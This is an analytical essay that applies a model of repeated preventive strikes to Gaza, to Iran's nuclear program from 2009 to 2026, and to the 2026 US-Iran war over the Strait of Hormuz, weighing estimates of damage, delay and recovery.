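Events in Gaza give the model some support. Egypt's crackdown on smuggling made rebuilding more expensive, yet by the end of the longest gap between operations, Hamas had a far larger arsenal than before. Gibilisco associates this pattern with more expensive rebuilding, although the ground war of 2014 could also explain the long gap.

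Iron Dome fits the model less well. By shooting down rockets, it should have reduced h, the harm Israel suffered from a capable Hamas. In the two-level example, halving h cuts the chance of rebuilding from 44% to 17%, because an attacker that suffers less harm needs a longer period of quiet to make a strike worthwhile. But Hamas built more rockets after Iron Dome entered service in 2011. One could answer that Iron Dome changed Israel's incentives, and that such changes are unimportant in Gibilisco's calibration.

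Berman and colleagues offer a rival explanation of the violence, that each side punishes attacks to deter larger ones. They found that both sides' responses were fairly stable, and they take this as evidence against a model in which attacks work by reducing capability. But that evidence mostly concerns daily exchanges of fire, and they attribute the calmer periods after large operations to lost capability. Punishment may therefore explain the small exchanges, while Gibilisco's cycles may explain the large operations.

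### From armed groups to states

Attackers can watch some state programs nearly as well as Gibilisco assumes. In July 2026, after months of air strikes on Iran, satellite images showed it quickly rebuilding underground missile bases and production sites, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026). In the model, the attacker also knows what rebuilding costs and how likely it is. But real attackers can see the work without knowing in advance how fast it will go. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated* described repairs that went faster than expected.

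Nuclear work is easier to hide, as Iraq showed after 1981. Hiding weakens deterrence but does not necessarily destroy it. Suppose the attacker strikes every rebuilt program it finds, but has only a limited chance of finding one in any period. With the numbers used above, if rebuilding costs 2, the target will stay weak when the chance of discovery is more than 29%. If rebuilding costs 4, a 13% chance is enough. These percentages match the strike rates in the cycles because the target cares only about how long it can expect to keep its program. Here a higher rebuilding cost makes the attacker's task easier, as common sense would suggest, because the target believes the attacker will strike whatever it finds.

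Unlike a rocket arsenal, a nuclear program also has an end point. Once a state has a usable bomb, its rivals may no longer dare to strike, so the attacker can't count on another chance. Suppose each period of waiting carries a 5% chance that the target finishes, and that this would harm the attacker by 50 more than another strike would. The expected harm from waiting rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5, which is more than the harm from a strike. The attacker should then strike every time, and a target that understands this should not rebuild in the open. Visible cycles of striking and rebuilding are therefore harder to explain for a program near the bomb than for one that makes rockets. If they occur, the target may doubt the attacker's resolve, or the attacker may think a bomb is still far off.

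Retaliation can have the opposite effect. In the two-level version, the attacker's loss from a strike, c, is fixed, but many states can hit back harder as their programs grow. If c rises above 20 in the example, striking is worse for the attacker than enduring the harm forever, and the only remaining outcome is unchecked capability. Israel came close to this position with Hezbollah in Lebanon before 2023. A target that understands this has reason to spend first on weapons that increase an attacker's losses, and only then on the capability it wants. The target in Gibilisco's model builds only one kind of capability, so it cannot make this choice.

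The assumption that capability lasts until the attacker destroys it is also only partly true of states. Machines wear out and specialists change jobs, as Iraq's nuclear scientists did after 1991, so an attacker may sometimes gain by waiting. But knowledge usually survives a strike. A team that has built one plant can probably build the next for less, so k falls from round to round. In the cycling equilibrium, a fall in k from 4 to 2 more than doubles the chance of a strike on a capable target and nearly halves the time between strikes. The target is capable less often, but only because the attacker strikes much more often, so a budget based on the early rounds would be too small.

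Governments can randomise in the model's sense without drawing lots, because the equilibrium requires only that the other side cannot predict the decision. A government may privately base its decision on elections, intelligence reports and pressure from allies, and the result still looks random from outside. At a small scale, the behavior of Israel and the Gazan groups fits this description. Berman and colleagues found that only one side attacked in nearly half of all episodes of fighting. They suggest that responding every time may be too great a burden, and that an unpredictable response forces the other side to take precautions constantly.

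The large operations look less random. Berman and colleagues describe them as planned campaigns, and Gazan militants attacked Israel 547 times in the 30 days before the three they studied. Someone watching the rocket fire could have guessed that an operation was likely. Attacks on state programs are rarer still, and a handful is too few to tell whether a government strikes 13% or 29% of the time. The target's planners can't tell either, so they have to guess when they decide whether to rebuild.

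## Iran's nuclear program, 2009 to February 2026

Saboteurs attacked Iran's nuclear program for more than fifteen years before any air force bombed its main sites. Most analysts attribute the attacks to Israel, sometimes with American help, though the two countries usually did not admit their part. Iran repaired the damage each time. IAEA inspectors visited the plants for most of those years and counted the centrifuges, so the actual repairs can be compared with what officials predicted.

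### Sabotage and repair

Stuxnet, a computer worm, appears to have made centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, break down while hiding the fault from the operators. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009. Albright, Brannan and Walrond estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them that winter. They could not prove the worm was to blame, because up to 10% of these machines broke in an ordinary year, but Natanz had lost roughly a year's worth in a few months.

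Early estimates put the delay from Stuxnet at three to five years. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, according to the Atlantic Council's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. The Cato Institute cites later assessments of a few months and notes that Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the attack. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, saw no setback. She thought the worm had even helped Iran, because it guarded its plants better afterward and could work quietly while the world believed the program was in trouble.

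Much of this disagreement is about how much Iran would have produced without the attack. Iran's output grew, but the attack could still have delayed the program by slowing that growth. Albright and colleagues noted that output was still far below what the machines were designed to achieve, and Barzashka accepted that it might have grown faster without the attack. Even so, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, when Iran agreed to freeze parts of the program.

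The nuclear deal of 2015 then took far more centrifuges out of use than Stuxnet had. Iran kept about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest model running and put thousands of others in storage. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the agreed limits.

In July 2020 an explosion at Natanz destroyed a workshop for assembling advanced centrifuges. *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020) reported that Iranian officials expected a delay of several months, while outside experts expected one or two years. Rouhi predicted that Iran would move more of its sensitive work underground and that hardliners would use the attack to justify restricting inspections. By 2021, Iran was building a new assembly plant in a tunnel near Natanz.

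The best-documented repair followed a second explosion at Natanz, which cut the plant's power on April 11, 2021. The centrifuges run in cascades, linked groups of about 170 machines. IAEA figures reproduced by the Crisis Group show that Iran was using 35 cascades there, with 5,930 machines, at the end of March. By May 24 it was using only 20 cascades (Murphy, *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites*, 2021). By August 25 it was using 36 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, 2021).

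| Attack | Damage | Recovery | Estimates of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009 to 2010 | About 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges | Output rose during the attack | None to five years |
| Natanz workshop, July 2020 | Assembly workshop destroyed | New plant under construction in a tunnel by 2021 | Several months to two years |
| Natanz power supply, April 2021 | From at least 35 cascades in use to 20 | 36 cascades in use by late August | "Minor" (Iran) to at least nine months |

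The longest estimate of the setback from the 2021 explosion at Natanz was nine months, given by two intelligence officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli explosion sets back Natanz enrichment facility by 9 months*. Iran needed half that time because it had spare centrifuges, some of which probably came from the roughly 13,000 that the newspaper reported were still in storage.

*Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* (JINSA, 2021) calculated that losing the centrifuges in the explosion added almost two months to Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Breakout time had been shrinking toward one month before the explosion. By September, Albright and colleagues estimated that it could again be as short as one month.

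Six days after the explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran’s Nuclear Program*, sees a pattern in such responses. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the program's leading scientist, was shot dead in November 2020, Iran raised enrichment to 20% and later made uranium metal, a step toward a bomb. After a drone attack on a centrifuge factory at Karaj in June 2021, Iran moved centrifuge production underground. Eisenstadt concludes that by 2021 sabotage had reached diminishing returns and may have become counterproductive, partly because Israel was reluctant to back it with military force. But Iran was already expanding the program in response to American sanctions, so the attacks may have affected the timing of these steps more than the program's direction.

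Attackers killed ten scientists from the program between 2007 and early 2025, including Fakhrizadeh. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, two political scientists draw on nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed weapons scientists. They conclude that targeting scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and may make a government want a bomb more. Tobey, in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, calls the possible gains "modest at best" and says such killings make a secret program harder for inspectors to monitor.

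### The strikes of June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked hundreds of places in Iran, including nuclear facilities, missile sites and military bases, according to Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran*. Israel also killed senior commanders, nuclear scientists and many of the scientists' relatives. The United States joined on June 22, when its bombers hit Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Iran launched missiles at Israel throughout the twelve-day war.

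Officials soon gave estimates of the delay that ranged from a few months to "many years".

| Source | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked in June | A few months | Setback to the program, from early evidence of damage |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months | Time until Iran could enrich some uranium again |
| Pentagon, July 2 | One to two years, probably closer to two | Setback to the program as a whole |
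| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Years | Recovery from the damage, especially the loss of the only known plant for making uranium metal |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Years | Time to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists several of these figures together, and Al-Monitor (2025) reported Ratcliffe's reasoning. Most of the figures are compatible. To make a bomb, Iran would have to enrich uranium further, turn it into metal and build a working device. Grossi estimated when Iran could restart enrichment on a small scale, while Ratcliffe pointed to a gap in Iran's ability to turn uranium into metal. Iran could therefore be months from enriching uranium and years from a weapon.

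The leaked estimate and the Pentagon's conflict, since both concerned the program as a whole. The leaked estimate drew on early evidence from Fordow, where the bombs had collapsed the entrance but not destroyed the underground halls, as Fortune (2025) reported. The White House called the leaked estimate "flat-out wrong". Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" the program, which gave officials a reason to prefer longer estimates of the delay. The Pentagon's spokesman repeated the claim of total obliteration at the same briefing where he estimated a delay of one to two years. Israeli officials told CNN that the delay was about two years, according to Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two*, although Israel's atomic energy commission had just announced "many years".

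Two years seems the most believable estimate of the delay to the program as a whole, since American and Israeli officials both gave that figure when they were specific. But under a policy of repeated strikes, the delay that matters depends on how much rebuilding triggers the next strike. An attacker that strikes as soon as Iran enriches any uranium may have to strike again within months, while one that waits until Iran nears its former capacity may have about two years. Over the long run, the policy costs almost four times as much if each strike delays the program by six months instead of two years.

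### What survived

*U.S. Aims in Iran Extend Beyond Nuclear Issues* (Grajewski, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed the enrichment plants, four plants that made or tested centrifuges, the laboratories for converting uranium and making metal, and several weapons research sites. Iranian officials said in November 2025 that the country was no longer enriching uranium. Much of what Iran would need to start again was harder to destroy, or may have been elsewhere during the strikes.

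The most important thing to survive was Iran's enriched uranium. Before the war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms at 60%. Albright and colleagues estimated in 2021 that roughly 40 kilograms is enough for one nuclear explosive, so the stock was enough for about eleven. Grajewski thinks most of it is probably in tunnels at Fordow and Isfahan, behind blocked entrances. Eisenstadt had warned before the war that even an extraordinarily successful attack might leave too much uranium. Iran's whole enriched stock was then enough for about twenty bombs, so destroying 90% of it would still leave enough for two.

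The damage to centrifuge manufacturing is less certain. Nobody outside Iran knows whether it moved parts and machinery before the American strikes, and Grajewski infers from the speed of rebuilding that more equipment survived than official assessments indicate. American investigators found after the Second World War that heavy machine tools often survived in bombed German factories and were soon back in use, which supports this inference. But centrifuges are more delicate than machine tools, and Iran has to import some other equipment, such as machines for making missile fuel. Israel destroyed twelve of these in October 2024, which cut Iran's production from two missiles a day to one a week. Israel expected the recovery to take at least a year.

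Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists over twelve days in June 2025, more than attackers had killed in the previous 18 years. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025) puts the total at almost 20. Of the eleven whom Israel named, ten had taught or held posts at universities, and only two were known to have done theoretical work on centrifuges. Their deaths probably hurt weapons design more than enrichment. Thousands of other specialists may remain, and some of them presumably studied under those killed.

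Iran may also have had sites it never declared to the IAEA. Grajewski found no confirmed evidence of a secret enrichment program, and argues that intelligence agencies could detect rebuilding on a meaningful scale. But Eisenstadt notes that a small secret plant would need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges. Such a plant could matter a great deal if Iran could access its uranium enriched to 60%, because most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done.

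### Harder to see and harder to reach

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the war. Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but by late February 2026 none had been inside the bombed ones for more than eight months. A Cairo agreement to restore inspections collapsed in the autumn. In November the IAEA reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the nuclear material at the bombed sites, according to SpaceWar. Returning inspectors would have to reconstruct where the uranium had been since June.

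In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), Iran's representative at the IAEA blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the loss of monitoring. That is only partly fair, because Iran had been limiting inspections since February 2021. Earlier sabotage also contributed. The attack on Karaj destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and its recorded data was missing when Iran handed over the remains. Each attack also made inspections look to hardliners like a way of helping the attacker. After the explosion at Natanz in 2020, an Iranian member of parliament accused the inspectors of spying.

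Iran was also building in ways that made its program harder to hit. At Pickaxe Mountain, south of Natanz, it was quickly extending an underground complex begun before the war. Eisenstadt's map puts the tunnels near Natanz deeper than Fordow. In October 2024, Israel had wrecked Taleghan 2, a building at the Parchin military site near Tehran, in one raid because it suspected weapons research there. Within 16 months, Iran was encasing the building in concrete and covering it with soil, which made it much harder to destroy.

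In early June 2025, the attackers knew where Iran's large enrichment plants were and roughly how much uranium it had. By February 2026 those plants were in ruins, the uranium was unaccounted for, and some of the remaining work was moving deeper underground. Any further strike would therefore depend more on spies and satellites and less on inspectors. Bombing could not locate the missing uranium, and might make it harder to find by burying more of the evidence.

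### A promise to return

Soon after the war, on July 9, 2025, Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, called for an "enforcement plan" to prevent Iran from rebuilding. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Trump in a private meeting that Israel would attack if Iran moved to restore its nuclear program, and Trump did not object, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JISS's *Prevention in Tehran?*. Ben Menachem wrote in *Israel prepares enforcement strategy to eliminate Iranian threat* that Israel was preparing to extend its "campaign between the wars" to Iran itself.

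This came closer to a standing strike policy than anything Israel had in Gaza, because rebuilding, rather than provocation, would trigger a strike. Officials left the threshold vague, but the JISS paper proposed that Israel respond with force to any attempt to rebuild nuclear facilities, convert or enrich uranium, restart centrifuge production or speed up missile manufacturing. That is a low threshold, and it covers missiles, which Iran regards as essential to its defense.

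The Israeli analyst Ehud Eilam argues for delaying the program by bombing it "over and over again, if necessary", which he considers far from ideal but much better than a nuclear-armed Iran. JISS adds that later rounds should be easier. Israel opened the June war with more than 200 aircraft, but once it had broken Iran's air defenses, it could strike with a few dozen. Israel had also shown that it could find its targets and was willing to act alone. JISS expects Iran to retaliate, and recommends that Israel respond with overwhelming force so that Iran prefers to avoid another war.

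These advantages may not last. Ben Menachem reported that Iran was already trying to rebuild its air defenses, and expected it to resume making missiles before enriching uranium. Israel would then have to choose between attacking those defenses regularly and facing a harder operation when the nuclear work resumed.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Shahin Berenji argues against repeated strikes on Iran for two main reasons. The war showed Iranian leaders that their missiles and allied militias could not protect them, so they may decide that only a bomb can. With no inspectors at the damaged sites, Israel will also find it hard to judge when to strike again and how hard. Berenji accepts that the June strikes gained enough time to look for a diplomatic solution, but thinks they also damaged Iran's trust in negotiations.

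The objection about inspectors is the stronger of the two. Iran's leaders may well want a bomb more than before, but they have also recently seen how thoroughly Israeli intelligence has penetrated the program, and rushing to build one could provoke the attack they fear. The loss of inspections has already happened. JISS acknowledges that repeated strikes require "sustained intelligence dominance", so its case depends on Israeli spies doing as well every year as they did in June 2025, against Iranians who now know what went wrong.

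Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch in Israeli military intelligence research, doubts that the gains justify the cumulative cost. Writing for the Stimson Center in early 2026, he noted that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear and missile programs six months after the war, and asked whether each round would "merely reset the clock". Even supporters of repeated strikes accept part of his argument. According to another JISS paper on the June war, such strikes weaken capabilities but have little effect on hostile intent. For that reason Eisenstadt wants a plan for using the time gained, such as a better nuclear deal, stronger regional defenses or pressure that might eventually bring down the regime. Any such plan that Israel and the United States had in the second half of 2025 produced no agreement on inspections or enrichment.

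### Self-defense without an imminent attack

Israel had reason to describe the danger as immediate, because a preventive attack rarely counts as lawful self-defense. Eyal Zamir, the army's chief of staff, said the operation was meant to eliminate an imminent existential threat and that Israel had reached the "point of no return".

The usual view is that an attack must be imminent before a country can strike in self-defense. Zamir argues that what must be imminent is the last good chance to stop the enemy from becoming able to attack. Supporters can argue that a small country cannot wait until a hostile government has a nuclear bomb, because by then self-defense may be impossible. But US intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran would have had to decide to build one, finish it and then decide to use it before any nuclear attack. Berenji calls the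 operation a preventive war, which fits the definition used here.

Israel's defenders can also argue that Israel and Iran were already at war. The two countries had exchanged direct attacks in April and October 2024, and Iran armed the militias that were fighting Israel. If that conflict was still under way, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. But the direct attacks had stopped more than seven months before June 2025, and the law would restrain very little if any past exchange of fire could justify a large attack at a time of the attacker's choosing. The United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel, so its legal case depended largely on Israel's.

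Repeated strikes are harder to justify legally. JISS would have Israel attack when Iran restarts a conversion plant, but if the June strikes set Iran back by two years, Israel could not plausibly call that restart a second "point of no return". Waiting until the danger is arguably imminent strengthens the legal case but risks acting too late, especially when the attacker cannot see the program clearly. Killing scientists raises a separate objection, because many people regard them as civilians.

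The law had little practical effect on the decision. The United States supported the Security Council's condemnation of Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, but in 2025 it took part in the strikes and could veto any resolution. Writing earlier about assassinations, Tobey had similarly predicted that a government which believes its survival is at stake will probably put survival above legal and ethical limits.

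### February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Trump said of the nuclear program, "We wiped it out, and they want to start all over again." He said he preferred a negotiated settlement, and talks were under way. Two American aircraft carriers and their escorts were within striking distance of Iran, with long-range bombers and additional fighters nearby. The White House had been told that these forces could attack within days.

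Grajewski argued on February 25 that this force was far larger than an attack on Pickaxe Mountain, Taleghan 2 and the remaining nuclear sites would require. Trump had also cited Iran's missiles and its violent treatment of protesters, and Grajewski suspected that the missiles were the main target. It was therefore unclear what Iran would have to stop doing to avoid another attack. There was no confirmed evidence that Iran had resumed enriching uranium, and neither the United States nor Israel had publicly stated how much rebuilding it would tolerate. War began on February 28, before the talks had produced an agreement.

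## The war with Iran, February to December 2026

The attack on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 was far larger than the periodic raids that supporters of repeated strikes had proposed. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and bombed targets across the country. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including regime change and preventing an Iranian nuclear bomb. A plan for repeated limited strikes emerged only six months later, when the war had settled neither issue. The plan targeted Iran's forces around the Strait of Hormuz rather than its nuclear program.

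The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through it in peacetime, according to *US strikes Iranian targets in the Strait of Hormuz, official says* (Price, Magdy and Becatoros, 2026). Iran closed it when the war began, and most of the later fighting was about reopening it.

| Attack on Iran | Main targets | Iranian response | Time to the next attack |
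|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 to April 8 | Leaders, missile forces, navy, nuclear sites, industry | Missiles and drones fired at Israel and the Gulf states; strait closed | Four weeks |
| May 7 and several days in June | Military sites, mostly near the coast | Attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan | Under two weeks |
| July 8 to late July | Air defenses, coastal radar, missiles, drones, small boats | Attacks on US bases in the Gulf states | About five weeks |
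| August 30 | Two launchers on Larak Island | Missiles fired at a US base in Jordan | Two days |
| September 1 | Air defenses, radar, boats, mine-laying equipment, communications | Missiles and drones fired at US bases | Two months |
| November 2 | Crews firing surface-to-air missiles | More attacks on shipping | US aircraft were hitting mine-laying sea drones in early December |

Israel took part in the first of these rounds. The United States carried out the others.

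### Six weeks of bombing and three weeks of peace

By late March, US forces had struck more than 11,000 targets. Iran's rate of fire dropped quickly, from about 480 ballistic missiles on the first day to 40 on the eleventh, by one analyst's count. But as in Gaza, the number of missiles fired was a poor guide to how many were left. A leaked US intelligence assessment concluded that Iran still had 70% of its missiles and launchers when the fighting stopped in early April.

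Pakistan arranged a truce that began on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on April 13 the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Both sides broke the truce. US forces bombed Iran on May 7 after Iran targeted American warships. They bombed it again in June, after President Trump blamed Iran for downing an Apache helicopter, and Iran retaliated against three neighboring countries, according to AP's *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

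On June 17, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran would reopen the strait, the United States would lift its blockade, and Iran would leave its nuclear sites as they were. Nine days later the United States bombed military positions near the strait in retaliation for a drone attack, according to Al Bawaba's *U.S. renews strikes on Iranian military sites near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The two governments restored the ceasefire on June 28, but it collapsed on July 8, three weeks after the signing, when the United States accused Iran of hitting several merchant ships and bombed the country in response.

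### The July campaign reaches its limit

In July the United States tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz with air strikes. By July 12, Iran had declared the strait closed again and struck a Cyprus-flagged ship (Raufoglu, *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*). That day US forces hit dozens of targets to reduce Iran's ability to attack shipping, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East (CENTCOM, 2026). On July 14 the United States reimposed its blockade.

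After about two weeks of strikes, the commander of the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, recommended stopping. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* gives his reasons, based on accounts from two people who knew his position. Cooper said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but his forces had now hit most of the targets on their list. He saw no point in continuing without taking the next step, a return to full-scale war to strike the 20% of targets left over from the spring.

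General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned privately that a shortage of air defense interceptors could make it harder to protect American troops and allies. The United States was running out of both useful targets and interceptors to stop the missiles Iran fired in return. Trump had been leaning toward resuming the full war, but on a Friday in late July he ordered a pause.

Cooper's advice is fairly strong evidence about the limits of bombing, since commanders rarely have a motive to understate what their own forces can still do. It is also consistent with a policy of repeated strikes. A commander who has run out of targets can stop, widen the war or wait for the enemy to build new ones, and "mowing the grass" means choosing to wait. But running out of listed targets does not mean that Iran had run out of weapons. On August 24, during the pause, a ship was hit in the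 strait hours after Washington announced new economic pressure on Iran, as Altman (2026) reported in *Ship Struck In Strait Of Hormuz Hours After Trump's "Economic D-Day" Campaign*.

### A plan for periodic strikes

The pause ended on August 30. US forces saw members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard preparing to fire rockets carrying sea mines from Larak Island and destroyed two launchers, according to Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat*. The United States had finished clearing mines from the main shipping lane the week before. If the American account is right, this was a preemptive strike, because the attack on shipping was imminent.

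Trump described a different purpose for the wave of September 1. He said Iran had been trying to rebuild its radar. "We waited until it was almost built, and then we hit it," he said, as quoted in *Trump's Iran strategy* (Noll, 2026). Noll also relays an Axios report that the administration was considering limited strikes, at regular intervals if necessary, to keep Iran from restoring its forces around the strait. An American official called this "mowing the grass".

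Trump was describing a strike threshold just short of completion. Waiting that long has some logic, because Iran pays for nearly all of a radar it never gets to use, and the United States needs fewer strikes than if it hit every building site. But the United States has to watch the work closely, which is feasible for a coastal radar and much harder for equipment inside a mountain. In Gibilisco's model, a target that expected to lose every radar this way would stop building them. Iran did not stop, perhaps because it expected some to survive or considered them cheap enough to lose.

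CENTCOM gave another reason for the same strikes, saying they followed attempted attacks on commercial shipping and American troops. CBS News' *U.S.-Iran War Latest* also linked them to hits on tankers. By this account, the strikes were a response to provocation, as Israel's large operations in Gaza had been. The two explanations can both be true, but if attacks were the trigger, Iran could rebuild without being struck by holding its fire, as Hamas had.

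The events of the autumn fit neither explanation. In early October, attackers struck at least ten vessels in a week, by the British navy's count, and US forces did not respond with strikes. On October 8, Trump promised not to attack Iran before the midterm elections on November 3. The promise can't have caused the surge in attacks, since most of them came earlier, but with it Trump was signaling to Iran that it could rebuild for almost four weeks without much risk.

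He did not quite keep the promise. On November 2, US forces struck Iranians who were using surface-to-air missiles against American forces in the strait, a US official told Price and colleagues. Iran had just fired at a US aircraft, according to CBS News' *U.S. strikes Iranian targets* (2026). This time the military did not announce the strike. It came shortly after Iran said it had a two-day plan to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks, and after Vice President JD Vance said he and Trump felt good about the chances of a settlement.

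The United States therefore had a plan for a standing strike policy in 2026 but did not follow it consistently. Elections and negotiations affected the timing of strikes at least as much as Iran's recovery did. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Trump to strike shortly before November 2, while other American allies in the region pressed him not to resume the war, according to AP's *US strikes in the Strait of Hormuz create more questions* (2026).

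In early December, Netanyahu asked for permission to attack Iran, and the administration discouraged him. Israel had promised in 2025 to strike whenever Iran rebuilt its nuclear program, but its freedom to do so now depended on a president who had other priorities.

Meanwhile Iran was sending sea drones to lay mines in the strait, and US forces destroyed two in one week. On December 4, an American F-16 crashed there. Trump said it might have been hit or had a mechanical fault. *Pentagon Said to Suspect Iranian Missile Downed US F-16 at Hormuz* (Khalil, 2026) relays Israeli press reports that the Pentagon suspected an Iranian missile. If so, Iran could still shoot down a modern fighter after US attacks on its air defenses in July, September and November.

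### How quickly Iran's forces recovered

The speed of Iran's recovery depended on what the bombs had destroyed. The Jerusalem Post, citing satellite images and interviews in the Wall Street Journal, described repairs at several military sites. The last row of the table below is based on the attacks on shipping.

| What was damaged | Sign of recovery | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge | Back in use | Days |
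| Tunnel entrances at a missile base near Kangavar | Dug out again, with a newly paved road | Weeks |
| Tunnel entrances at a missile base in Dezful | Iran was digging them out | Three months |
| A Revolutionary Guard shipyard on the Caspian Sea | Partly rebuilt | Three to four months |
| Plants for advanced missile parts such as carbon fiber | None yet; an outside expert's estimate | Months or years |
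| Forces that attack ships in the strait | A ship was hit during the pause | One month |

Iran recovered fastest where it had little to rebuild. At many missile bases, the attackers had collapsed the entrances without reaching the weapons inside, so Iran only had to dig. That also helps explain how it kept 70% of its missiles and launchers through six weeks of heavy bombing. Specialized factories are the slowest to recover, but Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst who studied one of the damaged missile plants, noted that Iran might have stored advanced parts underground. In that case, losing a factory would not affect missile production until the stock ran out.

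The one-month figure for attacks on ships is less certain. After the July pause, Axios described an informal arrangement of "quiet for quiet", so Iran may have been able to attack earlier but chosen not to. The true delay could be shorter than a month, but it is unlikely to have been much longer, since ships were being hit in large numbers again about a month after the September strikes.

In October, officials familiar with Western intelligence told Bloomberg that Iran had preserved its missile and drone factories and was refilling its stocks (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*). One official called Iran "well-stocked" with ballistic missiles and some anti-ship weapons, and said Russia was supplying more. A White House spokeswoman rejected the findings, saying Trump had destroyed Iran's ballistic missiles, the plants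 that make them and its navy during the spring campaign.

The White House's claim is hard to reconcile with later US strikes. CENTCOM listed Iranian missiles, drones and small boats among the targets it hit in July, and boats and maritime facilities again in September. If the spring campaign had destroyed them all, there would have been none left to hit. The Bloomberg report relied on anonymous sources who gave no figures for stocks or output. It is still good evidence that Iran was rebuilding its arsenal, but not of how much it had rebuilt.

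Foreign supplies make the delay harder to estimate. If Russia can replace missiles faster than Iran can make them, bombing Iranian factories gains less time than the damage suggests. The American blockade lengthens the delay by reducing the oil revenue Iran could spend on rebuilding. Trump said in December that the blockade had cost Iran more than $30 billion in oil revenue, according to Khalil.

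### The nuclear program in 2026

The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear program during the spring war. US aircraft used bunker-busting bombs on Natanz on March 21, and Israeli strikes damaged a heavy water complex near Arak and a plant that processes uranium ore. American and Israeli aircraft also hit the Parchin military site and the underground complex at Pickaxe Mountain. On April 1, Netanyahu said the campaign had removed Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons.

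In the later rounds, by contrast, none of the targets CENTCOM announced for July 12, August 30 and September 1 was a nuclear site. The summer and autumn strikes therefore provide little evidence about whether periodic bombing can restrain a nuclear program.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that images from June and July showed Iran covering the bomb holes at Parchin, with concrete mixers on site, and construction vehicles driving in and out of Pickaxe Mountain. The images showed no repairs at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. The work at Pickaxe Mountain may have broken the June memorandum. In 2025, JISS had called for force against any attempt to rebuild. Under that threshold, the attackers might have been expected to strike again at once.

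Israeli and American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in the autumn of 2025, which makes the work there more important. Their account supports Grajewski's suspicion that more equipment had survived the June 2025 strikes than official assessments indicated. It also means that the attackers in 2026 were partly targeting machines their previous campaign had missed.

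Iran's enriched uranium is the other large uncertainty. Iran still has enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs, according to IAEA estimates cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz. At roughly 40 kilograms a bomb, the Isfahan portion alone would be enough for six or seven bombs.

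Most of this uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without heavy equipment. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the stock at Isfahan through a narrow opening. Iran would take a serious risk by trying to remove the material because the United States watches the site constantly, but this surveillance has to continue indefinitely.

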